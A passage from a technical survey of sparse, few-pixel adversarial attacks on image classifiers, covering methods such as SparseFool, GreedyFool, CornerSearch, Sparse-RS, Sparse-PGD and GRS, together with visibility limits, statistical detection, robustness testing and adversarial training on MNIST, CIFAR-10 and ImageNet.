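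For someone testing an MNIST classifier, this limits how large a pixel budget makes sense. At k = 35, a classifier that never changed its answer would be wrong on many hand-edited digits, so perfect robust accuracy is not desirable. The attack's successes may still be genuine classifier errors, as the 97% for JSMA suggests. A tester can check by showing a sample of the altered images to people who have not seen the originals. It is unclear how serious the problem is at 5 or 10 pixels, because the study reports only an average for the hand edits and no results for a tighter limit. The study provides even less evidence about photographs, where redrawing an object would normally take many more pixels.

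The other two rows of the table involve a different dataset and much larger budgets than usual, so they don't show whether dense changes are safer or more dangerous than sparse ones. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the common 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the length of a perturbation that moves every value by 8/255. Sharif and colleagues also made these images with gradient attacks rather than by hand, steering towards high SSIM for the second group and low SSIM for the third. Still, at an L-infinity distance of 0.1, human accuracy fell by 12 points even on the images meant to look like the originals.

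Conversely, a change with a large norm can be hard to see. Sharif and colleagues point to photographs that earlier researchers had rotated or shifted slightly to fool a network. The pictures look almost the same as before, but at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values changed. An L0 budget would rule out such an attack, though a person might not notice it.

### Detecting sparse changes by statistics

A computer can look for traces that a person would miss or have no time to check. The simplest test sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and JSMA's dots raised this sum on MNIST. An isolated white pixel on a black background adds 4 to the sum because it differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours. Faint noise that raises a random half of the pixels in a black 28 × 28 image by 8/255 adds only about 0.7 in total.

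On a photograph, the dots can add too little to the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels to be noticed. A grey image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 100,000 neighbouring pairs. If the typical difference within a pair is 0.05, the unaltered image has a sum of about 250. Ten dots that each differ from their four neighbours by 0.5 would add 10, or 4%, and the sums of two ordinary photographs can easily differ by more than that. Comparing each pixel with its own neighbours would be more sensitive, but it would also flag glints, stars and dead pixels.

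*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines a batch of images together. Its detector uses features from the classifier's second-to-last layer rather than the pixels. One statistic compares the spread of the batch's features with that of a set of clean images. Another compares how the features of the two sets change when the detector adds small random noise to each image. The detector combines the two statistics, then mixes the clean and incoming images and redivides them at random many times. It raises an alarm if the real division shows a larger difference than 95% of the random ones, which keeps the false alarm rate near 5%.

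The CIFAR-10 tests used Sparse-PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 changed pixels, and L1-APGD with budgets of 10, 20 and 30. The combined detector caught the altered batches almost every time, with a slight drop at the smallest L1 budget. The spread statistic alone caught 97.7% of batches at that budget. The noise statistic caught only 23%, 48% and 72% at the three L1 budgets, but it caught every batch when Sparse-PGD changed 50 or 100 pixels. A sparse change can therefore leave a clear trace in the network's features.

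These results are for batches made up entirely of altered images, which favours the defender. When Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images into batches of 50, using a dense PGD attack with a limit of 4/255, the combined test's detection rate fell to 90% with 20 altered images and 35% with 10. The spread statistic alone still caught 78% of batches with 10 altered images, so the combination isn't always better than its parts. This kind of test is unlikely to detect a single altered image in ordinary traffic.

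The team also tested a PGD attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector at once. The combined detector caught 82% of batches of 10 images and nearly all larger batches. That attack was dense too, so the detection rate could be higher or lower for a sparse attack designed to evade the detector. An alarm doesn't prove there was an attack, because the test responds to any shift in the features it measures. A harmless change, such as a new camera, might set it off.

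## Making few-pixel changes less visible

An attacker can make a sparse perturbation harder to see by limiting how far each value moves, or by changing only pixels where people are unlikely to notice. With smaller changes, the attack has to alter more values, as in the linear example in the previous section. An attack that must avoid smooth areas, where changes are easier to see, can't use any influential pixels there. A minimum-norm attack then changes more pixels, and a fixed-budget attack succeeds less often.

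### The same cap for every value

SparseFool's solver keeps every value between a lower and an upper limit, normally 0 and 1. To make the changes less visible, Modas and colleagues narrow these limits to a distance δ on either side of the original value. In the earlier example, the gradient was (4, 3, 0), the gap was 1.2 and the first two values started at 0.9 and 0.2. With δ = 0.1, those two values can close only 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 of the 1.2 gap. In a real image, the solver would then move on to values with smaller gradients.

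Modas and colleagues tested SparseFool against ResNet-101 on 100 ImageNet images, using a range of caps (δ) on how far each pixel value could move. The attack fooled the network on every image at every cap. Once δ exceeded about 25 steps out of 255, the number of changed pixels stayed almost constant, so an attacker who uses SparseFool gains little by moving values more than a tenth of the range. Sen and colleagues' participants first noticed 96 scattered pixels on the panda photograph at 31 steps.

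Raising the cap from 25 to 255 could cut the number of changed values to as little as a tenth if every value's effect grew in proportion to its change. This did not happen, and the reason seems to be partly a weakness of SparseFool. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared SparseFool with its own attack on 5,000 ImageNet images, using Inception-v3. The table shows the median number of pixels changed. Both attacks fooled the network on every image at the three caps where they were compared.

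| Cap, in steps out of 255 | SparseFool | GreedyFool |
|---|---|---|
| 255 (no cap) | 80.5 | 27 |
| 100 | 94 | 41 |
| 10 | 615 | 222.5 |
| 5 | – | 472 |
| 2.5 | – | 1,121 |

Removing the cap of 100 reduced SparseFool's median pixel count by 14% and GreedyFool's by a third, so a better search can still use larger changes. When the cap was low, each halving slightly more than doubled GreedyFool's pixel count, which is close to what we would expect if a pixel's effect were proportional to the size of its change.

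Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoAdversary*, similarly found that targeted attacks changed more values when the cap on each change was lower. Their attack trains a second network alongside the perturbation to output a mask with values close to 0 or 1, and a penalty on the mask's sum keeps most of them at 0. When the cap fell from 16/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the average number of changed channel values rose from 131 to 320 for AutoAdversary and from 238 to 486 for GreedyFool, and both attacks still succeeded every time. JSMA's average rose from 248 to 441, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 78.9%.

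On ImageNet, AutoAdversary changed 12,855 channel values, or 4.8% of the total, when each change was capped at 4/255. With that many changes, it hardly counts as a few-pixel attack. The L1 attacks that Shirian and colleagues tested kept most of their success under such caps, but an L1 budget does not limit how many values change.

### Limits that follow the texture

A single cap treats a clear sky and a gravel path alike, although the gravel masks much larger changes. Croce and Hein instead calculate a separate limit for each value from its neighbours. For channel j of pixel i, let s^x_ij be the standard deviation of three values: the pixel's own and those of its left and right neighbours. Let s^y_ij be the same for the neighbours above and below. Then

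σ_ij = √min(s^x_ij, s^y_ij),

and the altered value y_ij has to satisfy

y_ij = (1 + λ_i σ_ij) × x_ij, with −κ ≤ λ_i ≤ κ,

as well as the box constraint. The attacker sets κ once for all images, for instance at 0.4 on CIFAR-10. For grey images the rule is y_i = x_i + λ_i σ_i, with κ at 0.8 on MNIST.

The table applies the colour rule to one channel of a pixel whose value is 0.5, with κ = 0.4.

| Patch | Left, pixel, right | Above, pixel, below | σ | Largest change |
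|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Textured | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.286 | 0.057 (15 steps) |

In the textured patch, the standard deviations are 0.163 and 0.082. The square root of the smaller one is 0.286, and 0.4 × 0.286 × 0.5 = 0.057.

Taking the smaller deviation rules out changes along edges aligned with the image's axes. Pixel values along a vertical edge do not vary from top to bottom, so the limit there is zero. In an example from Croce and Hein, altered pixels along such an edge stand out even though their colour resembles that of some neighbours. Diagonal edges vary both horizontally and vertically, so the rule permits changes there.

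The square root lets the attack make larger changes in faint texture, because a ninefold difference in variation becomes a threefold difference in the limit. All three channels of a pixel share one λ_i, so the pixel mostly gets lighter or darker and roughly keeps its hue.

These limits make the attack much weaker. Croce and Hein added them to CornerSearch and PGD₀, then attacked ordinary networks on 500 images. The table shows robust accuracy, with the pixel budget in brackets.

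| Dataset | Attack | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD₀ | 3.6% (15) | 49.2% (50) |
| | CornerSearch | 9.2% (15) | 80.4% (50) |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD₀ | 7.0% (10) | 27.6% (100) |
| | CornerSearch | 2.2% (10) | 52.4% (100) |

On CIFAR-10, the limited attacks fooled the network less often than the unlimited ones, even with ten times the pixel budget. The limits can also sharply increase the number of pixels changed in a single image. In one ImageNet example, that number rose from about 20 (0.04% of the pixels) to about 1,350 (2.7%).

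Because the budgets differ, the robust accuracies do not show how much the limits reduce the attack's success at a given number of pixels. Dong and colleagues ran both versions of PGD₀ at equal budgets on ImageNet, and the table shows how often each fooled Inception-v3.

| Pixels allowed | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the limits | 28.3% | 38.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 92.6% |
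| With the limits | 17.5% | 22.6% | 37.8% | 48.1% | 61.9% |

PGD₀ needed 200 pixels with the limits to match its results with 50 pixels and no limits. On CIFAR-10, the limits cut its success rate at 10 pixels from 75.5% to 40.9%.

The rule also fails to prevent some visible contrast, because it compares each pixel only with its original neighbours. PGD₀ sometimes lightens one pixel and darkens the next, which creates contrast that neither change would create alone. Croce and Hein found PGD₀'s changes more visible than CornerSearch's at the same κ. Lowering κ to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 made them less visible but reduced the success rate.

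A model trained to resist inconspicuous sparse changes may have almost no resistance to conspicuous ones. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network against the limited attack. Its robust accuracy was 62.8% when limited PGD₀ could change 100 pixels, but only 6.0% when ordinary PGD₀ could change 10 pixels.

### GreedyFool and its visibility map

Dong and colleagues object that a rule based on adjacent pixels ignores what the image shows. GreedyFool uses a learned map instead, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how visible a change there would be. The attack has an adding stage and a removing stage:

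1. Compute the gradient of the margin at the current image.
2. Multiply each pixel's gradient by a weight from the map. The weight is 0 for the 30% of pixels where changes would be most visible, 1 for the 25% where they would be least visible, and in between for the rest.
3. Add the pixels with the largest products to the set of chosen pixels. Large caps add one pixel per round, and small caps add one more in each round than in the last.
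4. Move all the chosen pixels along the gradient, within the cap, and return to step 1 until the network misclassifies the image.
5. Restore the pixel with the smallest change and try the remaining perturbation at several strengths. If any version still fools the network, keep the weakest one that does. Otherwise, put the change back and mark the pixel as necessary.
6. Repeat step 5 until every remaining pixel is marked.

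GreedyFool readjusts every chosen pixel in each round, so it can correct poor values it set earlier. It also keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries. Dong and colleagues tested a version without the map or the removing stage and found that using only the signs of the entries, as many dense attacks do, raised the mean number of changed pixels from 537 to 1,149 at a cap of 10.

Two networks trained against each other produce the map. The generator assigns each pixel a visibility score, and the training procedure adds random noise of up to 8/255, with less noise where the score is high. The discriminator learns to distinguish the noisy images from clean ones. The generator could make them indistinguishable by scoring every pixel as highly visible, which would remove the noise, so a penalty on high scores prevents this.

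The map therefore shows where a network has trouble detecting faint noise. It was trained without human judgements, and it may be a poor guide to isolated changes of 100 or 255 steps, which are far larger than the noise used in training.

Dong and colleagues measured the downside of using the map on ImageNet with a cap of 10. They also trained a neural network to tell altered images from clean ones, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

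| Version | Median pixels | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding stage only | 188 | 75.7% |
| Adding and removing | 161 | 75.4% |
| Adding with the map | 243.5 | 68.5% |
| Adding with the map, and removing | 222.5 | 67.9% |

With both stages, the map raised the median number of changed pixels by 38% and made the altered images somewhat harder for the detector to recognise. The removing stage reduced this number but barely affected detection.

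Tight caps on how much each pixel can change reduce the success rate more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. With 1,000 pixels on ImageNet, GreedyFool reached a chosen class in 84.9% of attempts without a cap, 84.3% with a cap of 100 and 8.2% with a cap of 10.

### SAIF: choosing the mask and the change together

GreedyFool adds pixels gradually, whereas SAIF searches over all positions and sizes of change at once. In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) write the altered image as x + s ⊙ p, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The perturbation p changes each value by at most ε. The mask s has one entry between 0 and 1 for each channel value, and its entries sum to at most k. The figures below come from this preprint, which Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2025) later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

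SAIF optimises both parts with Frank-Wolfe steps, as Duhme and colleagues did for general Lp norms. In each round, the attack does the following:

1. Compute the gradients of the loss with respect to s and p.
2. Find the best allowed p if the loss were linear, which moves every value by the full ε in the helpful direction.
3. Find the best allowed s in the same sense, which is 1 at the k most helpful entries and 0 elsewhere.
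4. Move s and p part of the way towards these targets, with shorter moves in later rounds and whenever a move fails to improve the loss.

The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks on ImageNet with Inception-v3. The budgets count channel values, which puts GreedyFool at a disadvantage because it selects whole pixels.

| Cap, in steps out of 255 | Values allowed | SAIF | GreedyFool | SparseFool |
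|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 100 | 100% | 35.3% | 32.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 90.0% | 23.2% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 40.5% | 38.9% |

In targeted attacks, SAIF succeeded on every image when it changed 600 values and each change was capped at either 255 or 100. With a cap of 10 and 3,000 changed values, it succeeded on 90.3% of the images.

These figures may be unreliable because limiting the sum of the mask does not limit the number of nonzero entries. Suppose k is 2 and the mask is 1 at values A and B. If the next step moves halfway towards a mask that selects A and C, the result is 1 at A and ½ at B and C. The sum is still 2, but three values now change. The preprint's algorithm has no step that removes the extra entries, although the reported success rates are supposed to cover only perturbations that change at most k values.

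On CIFAR-10, SAIF reportedly fooled a VGG-16 network on 91.2% of the images by changing a single channel value. CornerSearch needed a median of two pixels on a different CIFAR-10 network. The difference in networks could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Anyone who uses SAIF should count the nonzero entries in its final perturbations.

Some of the competing attacks also did suspiciously badly. Imtiaz and colleagues report that PGD₀ without a cap fooled Inception-v3 on 7.8% of images with 200 changed values. Dong and colleagues measured 61.1% for the same attack and architecture with 50 changed pixels, which is at most 150 values. SAIF may still be a strong attack, but its lead in these tables is unreliable.

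### How the papers support "imperceptible"

None of the five papers that introduced these methods reports a test with human observers.

| Work | Restriction | Evidence of low visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Modas and colleagues | One cap for all values | Example pictures at several caps |
| Croce and Hein | Limits from neighbouring pixels | Example pictures, some enlarged |
| Dong and colleagues | Cap and learned map | Example pictures and two machine detectors |
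| Li and colleagues | One cap for all values | Norms and one set of example pictures |
| Imtiaz and colleagues | One cap for all values | Example pictures |

The pictures make it plausible that the restrictions help, especially where a paper shows the same photograph with and without them. However, the researchers chose the examples and knew where to look for the changes. Imtiaz and colleagues call their changes imperceptible even without a cap, but also note that the changes are slightly noticeable on a plain beige couch.

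Machine detection rates are poor evidence of whether people would notice a change. One of the two detectors that Dong and colleagues used comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It caught 99.4% of images from a dense attack that changed no pixel value by more than one step out of 255, which few people would see, but only 74.4% of SparseFool's uncapped images, whose changes Dong and colleagues call obvious to a human. A low detection rate still helps an attacker who has to get past such a detector.

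Different norms can also rank the same attacks differently. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues compared AutoAdversary, with each change capped at 8/255, to Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. Both changed about 5,600 channel values. AutoAdversary's largest change was less than half as big (0.031 against 0.068), but its L2 norm was nearly twice as large (2.22 against 1.26). Li and colleagues conclude from the smaller maximum that people are less likely to notice AutoAdversary's changes, but the comparison alone cannot establish this.

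A direct test would be to show people a mix of unaltered images and images from capped and uncapped versions of the same attack, and ask which were altered. Both versions should fool the network equally often, so that the capped one changes as many extra pixels as it needs. Half the participants could see the original alongside each image, to measure how much the comparison helps.

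## Testing a classifier against few-pixel attacks

The number of pixels an attack changes is only an upper bound on the number an attacker needs, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Testers can't detect this error from the result alone, but they can reduce the risk by running several strong attacks that search in different ways. On very small networks, they can also compute a lower bound.

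### How much a weak attack flatters the model

In 2019, Croce and Hein ran five attacks on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. One of them, the pointwise attack, starts from a heavily altered image that already fools the network and restores pixels one at a time, using only the network's outputs. The table gives the mean and median number of pixels each attack changed.

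| Attack | Uses gradients | MNIST success | MNIST pixels | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | yes | 99.6% | 83.9 / 46 | 100% | 54.5 / 47 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | yes | 87.9% | 46.0 / 44 | 100% | 16.6 / 11 |
| SparseFool | yes | 100% | 19.4 / 12 | 100% | 16.1 / 12 |
| Pointwise | no | 92.4% | 8.8 / 8 | 100% | 4.6 / 3 |
| CornerSearch | no | 97.4% | 9.2 / 7 | 99.6% | 2.75 / 2 |

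A tester who ran only JSMA would have concluded that a typical CIFAR-10 image needed 47 altered pixels, when two were enough. The gradient-free attacks also did better than the three gradient-based ones on both datasets, even though they had less information about the network.

Which attack is strongest depends on the network. Croce and Hein also tested MNIST networks trained in different ways, allowing 15 altered pixels. The table shows robust accuracy on 500 images.

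| Training | SparseFool | PGD₀ | Pointwise | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 3.6% | 25.6% | 9.2% |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 96.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 attacks | 85.0% | 34.0% | 73.0% | 55.4% |
| Against PGD₀ | 63.6% | 74.6% | 55.8% | 39.8% |

The L-infinity-trained network looked almost perfectly robust when tested with SparseFool, but CornerSearch fooled it on every image. This is probably because the network had learned to ignore small changes in brightness, so its gradients gave little information about large ones. PGD₀ was the strongest attack on the L2-trained network. The network trained against PGD₀ looked most robust when tested with PGD₀.

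A tester should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. The resulting robust accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack, and it is often lower because different attacks fail on different images.

### Searching without gradients

The one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai introduced in 2017, can change several pixels despite its name. It describes each changed pixel of a colour image with five numbers, for its row, column and three colour values. It then improves a population of candidate changes by differential evolution, which creates a new candidate from three existing ones, a, b and c:

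new candidate = a + F × (b − c).

If F is 0.5 and the three candidates are in columns 4, 20 and 12, the new one is in column 8. It replaces an existing candidate only if it brings the attack closer to success. Combining candidates this way works best when nearby positions and similar colours have similar effects, which is only roughly true of a network. The search also becomes harder as the number of pixels grows, which may explain why the attack needed a median of 74 pixels on MNIST in tests by Modas and colleagues.

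After CornerSearch has tried each pixel alone in the eight extreme colours, it sorts these one-pixel changes, for every rival class, by how much they help that class overtake the correct one. It makes one more list for reaching any wrong class. It then draws k changes from the top N of a list, where the change in place i has probability

(2N − 2i + 1) / N².

CornerSearch draws k changes at a time, applies them together and checks the prediction. With N = 100, it draws the best change 199 times as often as the hundredth. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein allowed 1,000 draws for each of the ten lists at every k from 2 to 50, so an image on which every attempt fails takes about 498,000 runs of the network. Each draw starts from the original image, so a bad draw doesn't affect later ones. However, the lists record only how each change works alone, not in combination.

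Sparse-RS, a random search that Croce and colleagues published in 2022, starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme colours. In each step it swaps some of them for other random pixels, coloured the same way, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. It swaps many pixels at first and only one or two near the end. Each step takes one run of the network.

Keeping only improvements makes a large difference even when the choice of pixels is blind. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (hereafter the GRS preprint, after the attack it introduces) shows this with a simplified model, in which γ of the N pixels are helpful and the attack succeeds once it has r of them. If j helpful pixels are already in place, a random swap removes an unhelpful one with probability (k − j)/k and adds a helpful one with probability (γ − j)/(N − k). Starting with no helpful pixels, the expected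 number of steps is

Σ k(N − k) / ((k − j)(γ − j)), for j from 0 to r − 1.

Suppose an attack changes 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, 50 of the image's pixels are helpful to change, and the attack needs at least 10 of those among its 20. The estimate is then about 300 steps. A blind attack that accepts every step would succeed at most about once in 70 million steps.

### Searching with gradients

PGD₀ adapts projected gradient descent to a limit of k pixels. It moves the whole image along the gradient, then finds the nearest image that differs from the original in at most k pixels and has only valid values. For each pixel it calculates

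gain = (distance from original to proposed value)² − (distance from clipped to proposed value)²,

and keeps the k pixels with the largest gains. Suppose k is 1 and two grey pixels start at 0.9 and 0.2, with proposed values of 1.5 and 0.65. The first pixel has the larger proposed change, but clipping it to 1 reduces its gain to 0.6² − 0.5² = 0.11. The second pixel's gain is 0.45² = 0.20, so PGD₀ keeps the second.

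Zhong and Liu say PGD₀ is prone to getting stuck. The projection resets every unselected pixel to its original value, so a new pixel has to displace one whose change has built up over many steps. On the 89 ImageNet images from Croce and Hein's 2019 tests, PGD₀ succeeded on 39.3% with a limit of 100 pixels, a lower rate than SparseFool or CornerSearch.

The minimum-norm attack σ-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the L0 norm with a smooth sum that has a useful gradient:

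‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ).

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. The attack lowers this sum and the margin together. After each step, it removes all changes below a threshold. It raises the threshold if the image fools the network and lowers it otherwise.

The sum counts channel values, which puts σ-zero at a disadvantage when a test on colour images counts pixels. This may partly explain why σ-zero failed to break far more CIFAR-10 images at 20 pixels than the ensemble sparse-AutoAttack did.

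Like SAIF, Sparse-PGD multiplies a proposed change p for every channel value by a mask m, but its mask is always exactly 1 at k pixels and 0 elsewhere. Because gradient steps cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones directly, each pixel also has a continuous score. The attack repeats the following steps:

1. Set the mask to 1 at the k pixels with the highest scores.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
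3. Move the values in p by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's signs, within the valid range.
4. Adjust the scores as if the mask depended on them smoothly.
5. If the mask has stayed the same for three steps without success, draw new random scores.

Zhong and Liu use two versions of step 3. The projected version updates p only at the k selected pixels, which refines the current choice. The unprojected version updates p at every pixel, so a newly selected pixel already has a promising value. Neither version is stronger on every network.

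### The ensemble and its results

Sparse-AutoAttack runs unprojected Sparse-PGD, projected Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in that order, for up to 10,000 steps each. It stops testing an image once one attack succeeds. If a gradient calculation counts as two runs of the network, an image on which all three attacks fail takes the equivalent of 70,000 runs.

Zhong and Liu compared the ensemble with other attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 20 changed pixels. The table shows robust accuracy, using the better of the two versions of Sparse-PGD.

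| Training | SparseFool | SAIF | PGD₀ | CornerSearch | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 54.5% | 42.7% | 21.4% | 27.8% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Against L2 attacks | 55.0% | 48.0% | 17.2% | 30.4% | 10.5% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Against L1-APGD | 65.4% | 55.6% | 39.8% | 32.3% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.9% |
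| Against PGD₀ | 62.8% | 47.9% | 56.0% | 16.5% | 2.9% | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 81.2% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 52.1% | 36.2% | 75.3% | 36.2% |

SparseFool failed on about half the images against the networks trained on L-infinity and L2 attacks, although the ensemble succeeded on nearly all of them. SAIF, whose published lead over other attacks looked doubtful, was also weak against every adversarially trained network. The network trained on L1 attacks was the most robust of those not trained on pixel-limited attacks. Zhong and Liu suggest this is because L1 is the closest convex approximation to L0.

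CornerSearch led in 2019, but Sparse-RS has since beaten it on every network tested. Sparse-RS was also about ten times as fast, taking 59 minutes to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 604 minutes for CornerSearch.

### How well gradients predict a full pixel change

The GRS preprint calculates how wrong the gradient can be about a full change to one pixel. Let g be the gradient of the margin at one pixel and v the change to that pixel's C channels. The true change in margin, Δm, satisfies

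|Δm − g · v| ≤ λC/2,

where λ limits how fast the gradient can vary as the pixel changes. The proof follows the pixel from its old value to its new one. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient has drifted by at most λt‖v‖, and adding up the effect of this drift along the path gives λ‖v‖²/2. No channel can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

Suppose the gradient predicts that changing a colour pixel will lower the margin by 0.6. If λ is 0.3, the error is at most 0.45, so the margin must fall by at least 0.15. If λ is 1, the error could be as large as 1.5, so the margin might rise by as much as 0.9. When each channel moves by 8/255, the same bound is about 1,000 times smaller, which helps explain why gradients work so much better for dense attacks. The preprint does not estimate λ, and common networks are smooth only in pieces, so the bound explains why the errors occur but does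 not predict their size.

The preprint also measured the errors directly. It paused the search shortly before step 1,000 on images that were still unbroken and tried every possible single-pixel addition. The table shows the rank correlation between the gradient's predictions and the true effects, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means one no better than chance.

| Networks | Ranking pixels to add | Ranking changed pixels to remove |
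|---|---|---|
| Nine robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against Sparse-PGD | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| Ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| Four robustly trained ImageNet networks | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

The pixel ranking can be least reliable at the top, where a greedy attack selects pixels. On two ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% of pixels had a predicted effect on the margin of −0.07 to −0.08, but their average true effect was +0.02 to +0.05. Adding one of these pixels to the attack would therefore usually have increased the margin instead of reducing it.

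These results count against choosing pixels by saliency. JSMA relies on a saliency ranking and keeps every change, whether or not it helped. GreedyPixel, a 2025 attack, processes pixels in an order fixed by the gradient at the original image, which can work poorly. When limited to 5 pixels on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, GreedyPixel left robust accuracy at 61.1%, compared with 6.8% for Sparse-RS.

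The measurements may overstate the problem for easy images, because they cover only images that had survived hundreds of steps. On the nine robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, gradient-guided swaps succeeded 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random ones around step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as often around step 1,000. Gradients may therefore be more useful in JSMA's first few rounds than the correlations suggest. A simple way to improve any saliency attack would be to run the network after each change and undo any that did not improve the loss.

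Gradients are more useful for choosing a new pixel's colour. Of the eight extreme colours, the one matching the gradient's signs was the best for 26% to 36% of pixels on the robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance. Gradient rankings of which pixels to remove were also fairly reliable on ImageNet, which supports Carlini and Wagner's use of gradients for that step.

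### Gradient-guided Random Search

The GRS preprint turns these measurements into an attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, it starts with k random pixels and keeps only swaps that improve the loss, but it uses the gradient to propose them:

1. Score each unchanged pixel by how much the gradient predicts it could lower the margin, and each changed pixel by how much it seems to contribute now.
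2. Draw the pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for high scores.
3. Draw the pixels to remove with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least.
4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient's signs indicate.
5. Run the network. Keep the swap if the loss improves, and otherwise avoid proposing the same pixels again until a later swap succeeds.

The probability of drawing a pixel is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's score in standard deviations from the mean and T is a temperature. GRS uses T = 4 for additions, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals it uses T = 1, which makes such a pixel 7.4 times as likely. In a trial on two ImageNet networks, lowering the temperature for additions to 1 raised robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% on one and from 7.8% to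 11.0% on the other, probably because the attack kept drawing the same few top-ranked pixels.

The table compares robust accuracy under GRS and the ensemble's parts, again using the better version of Sparse-PGD. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images.

| Network | Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
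|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 | 20 | 10.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained ResNet-18 | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, same with TRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
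| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robustly trained transformer | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

Across the 18 main settings, GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble on eight, level with it on nine and clearly weaker on one. That one was the L2-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where the ensemble broke 50 images that GRS missed and GRS broke 15 that the ensemble missed. The ensemble was also significantly stronger on the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 when the budget rose to 100 pixels, leaving 0.3% of images correctly classified, against 0.9% for GRS. On an image that resists every attack, GRS needs three-sevenths as much computation as the ensemble. The saving is smaller on images that the ensemble breaks early, because it then skips its remaining attacks. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as running all the ensemble's attacks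 in full.

On the network trained against Sparse-PGD, GRS cut robust accuracy from 75.0% to 34.8%, but Sparse-RS alone had already cut it to 35.2%. Any tester who ran a gradient-free attack would have found the weakness without GRS.

Zhong and Liu attribute Sparse-PGD's failure on such networks to the pixel limit, because projecting updates to satisfy it moves them away from the gradient's direction. The GRS preprint instead attributes the failure to accepting every step. A version of GRS that accepted every swap left the TRADES network with 87.2% robust accuracy, compared with 58.0% for standard GRS. The rule for accepting steps therefore matters a great deal, but the negative correlations show that the gradients on these networks are also misleading. The preprint cannot fully explain why GRS still beats Sparse-RS on them.

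These figures for GRS come from the preprint that introduces it. Zhong and Liu's separate results closely match the preprint's figures for Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS on the Sparse-PGD-trained network, which supports the baseline figures but doesn't test GRS. For now it makes sense to run GRS alongside the ensemble rather than in place of it. On the ImageNet transformer, the two together left 23.4%, three points less than GRS alone.

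### Training against sparse attacks

Adversarial training needs new altered images for every update, so the attack has to work in few steps. Sparse-RS is too weak at 20 steps, and Zhong and Liu report that training with it gave trivial robustness. They instead use 20 steps of Sparse-PGD, choosing the projected or unprojected version at random for each batch. They also redraw the scores less often than in testing and allow more changed pixels. The CIFAR-10 networks tested with 20 changed pixels were trained with 120.

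| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| PGD₀ | 77.5% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀ with TRADES | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |

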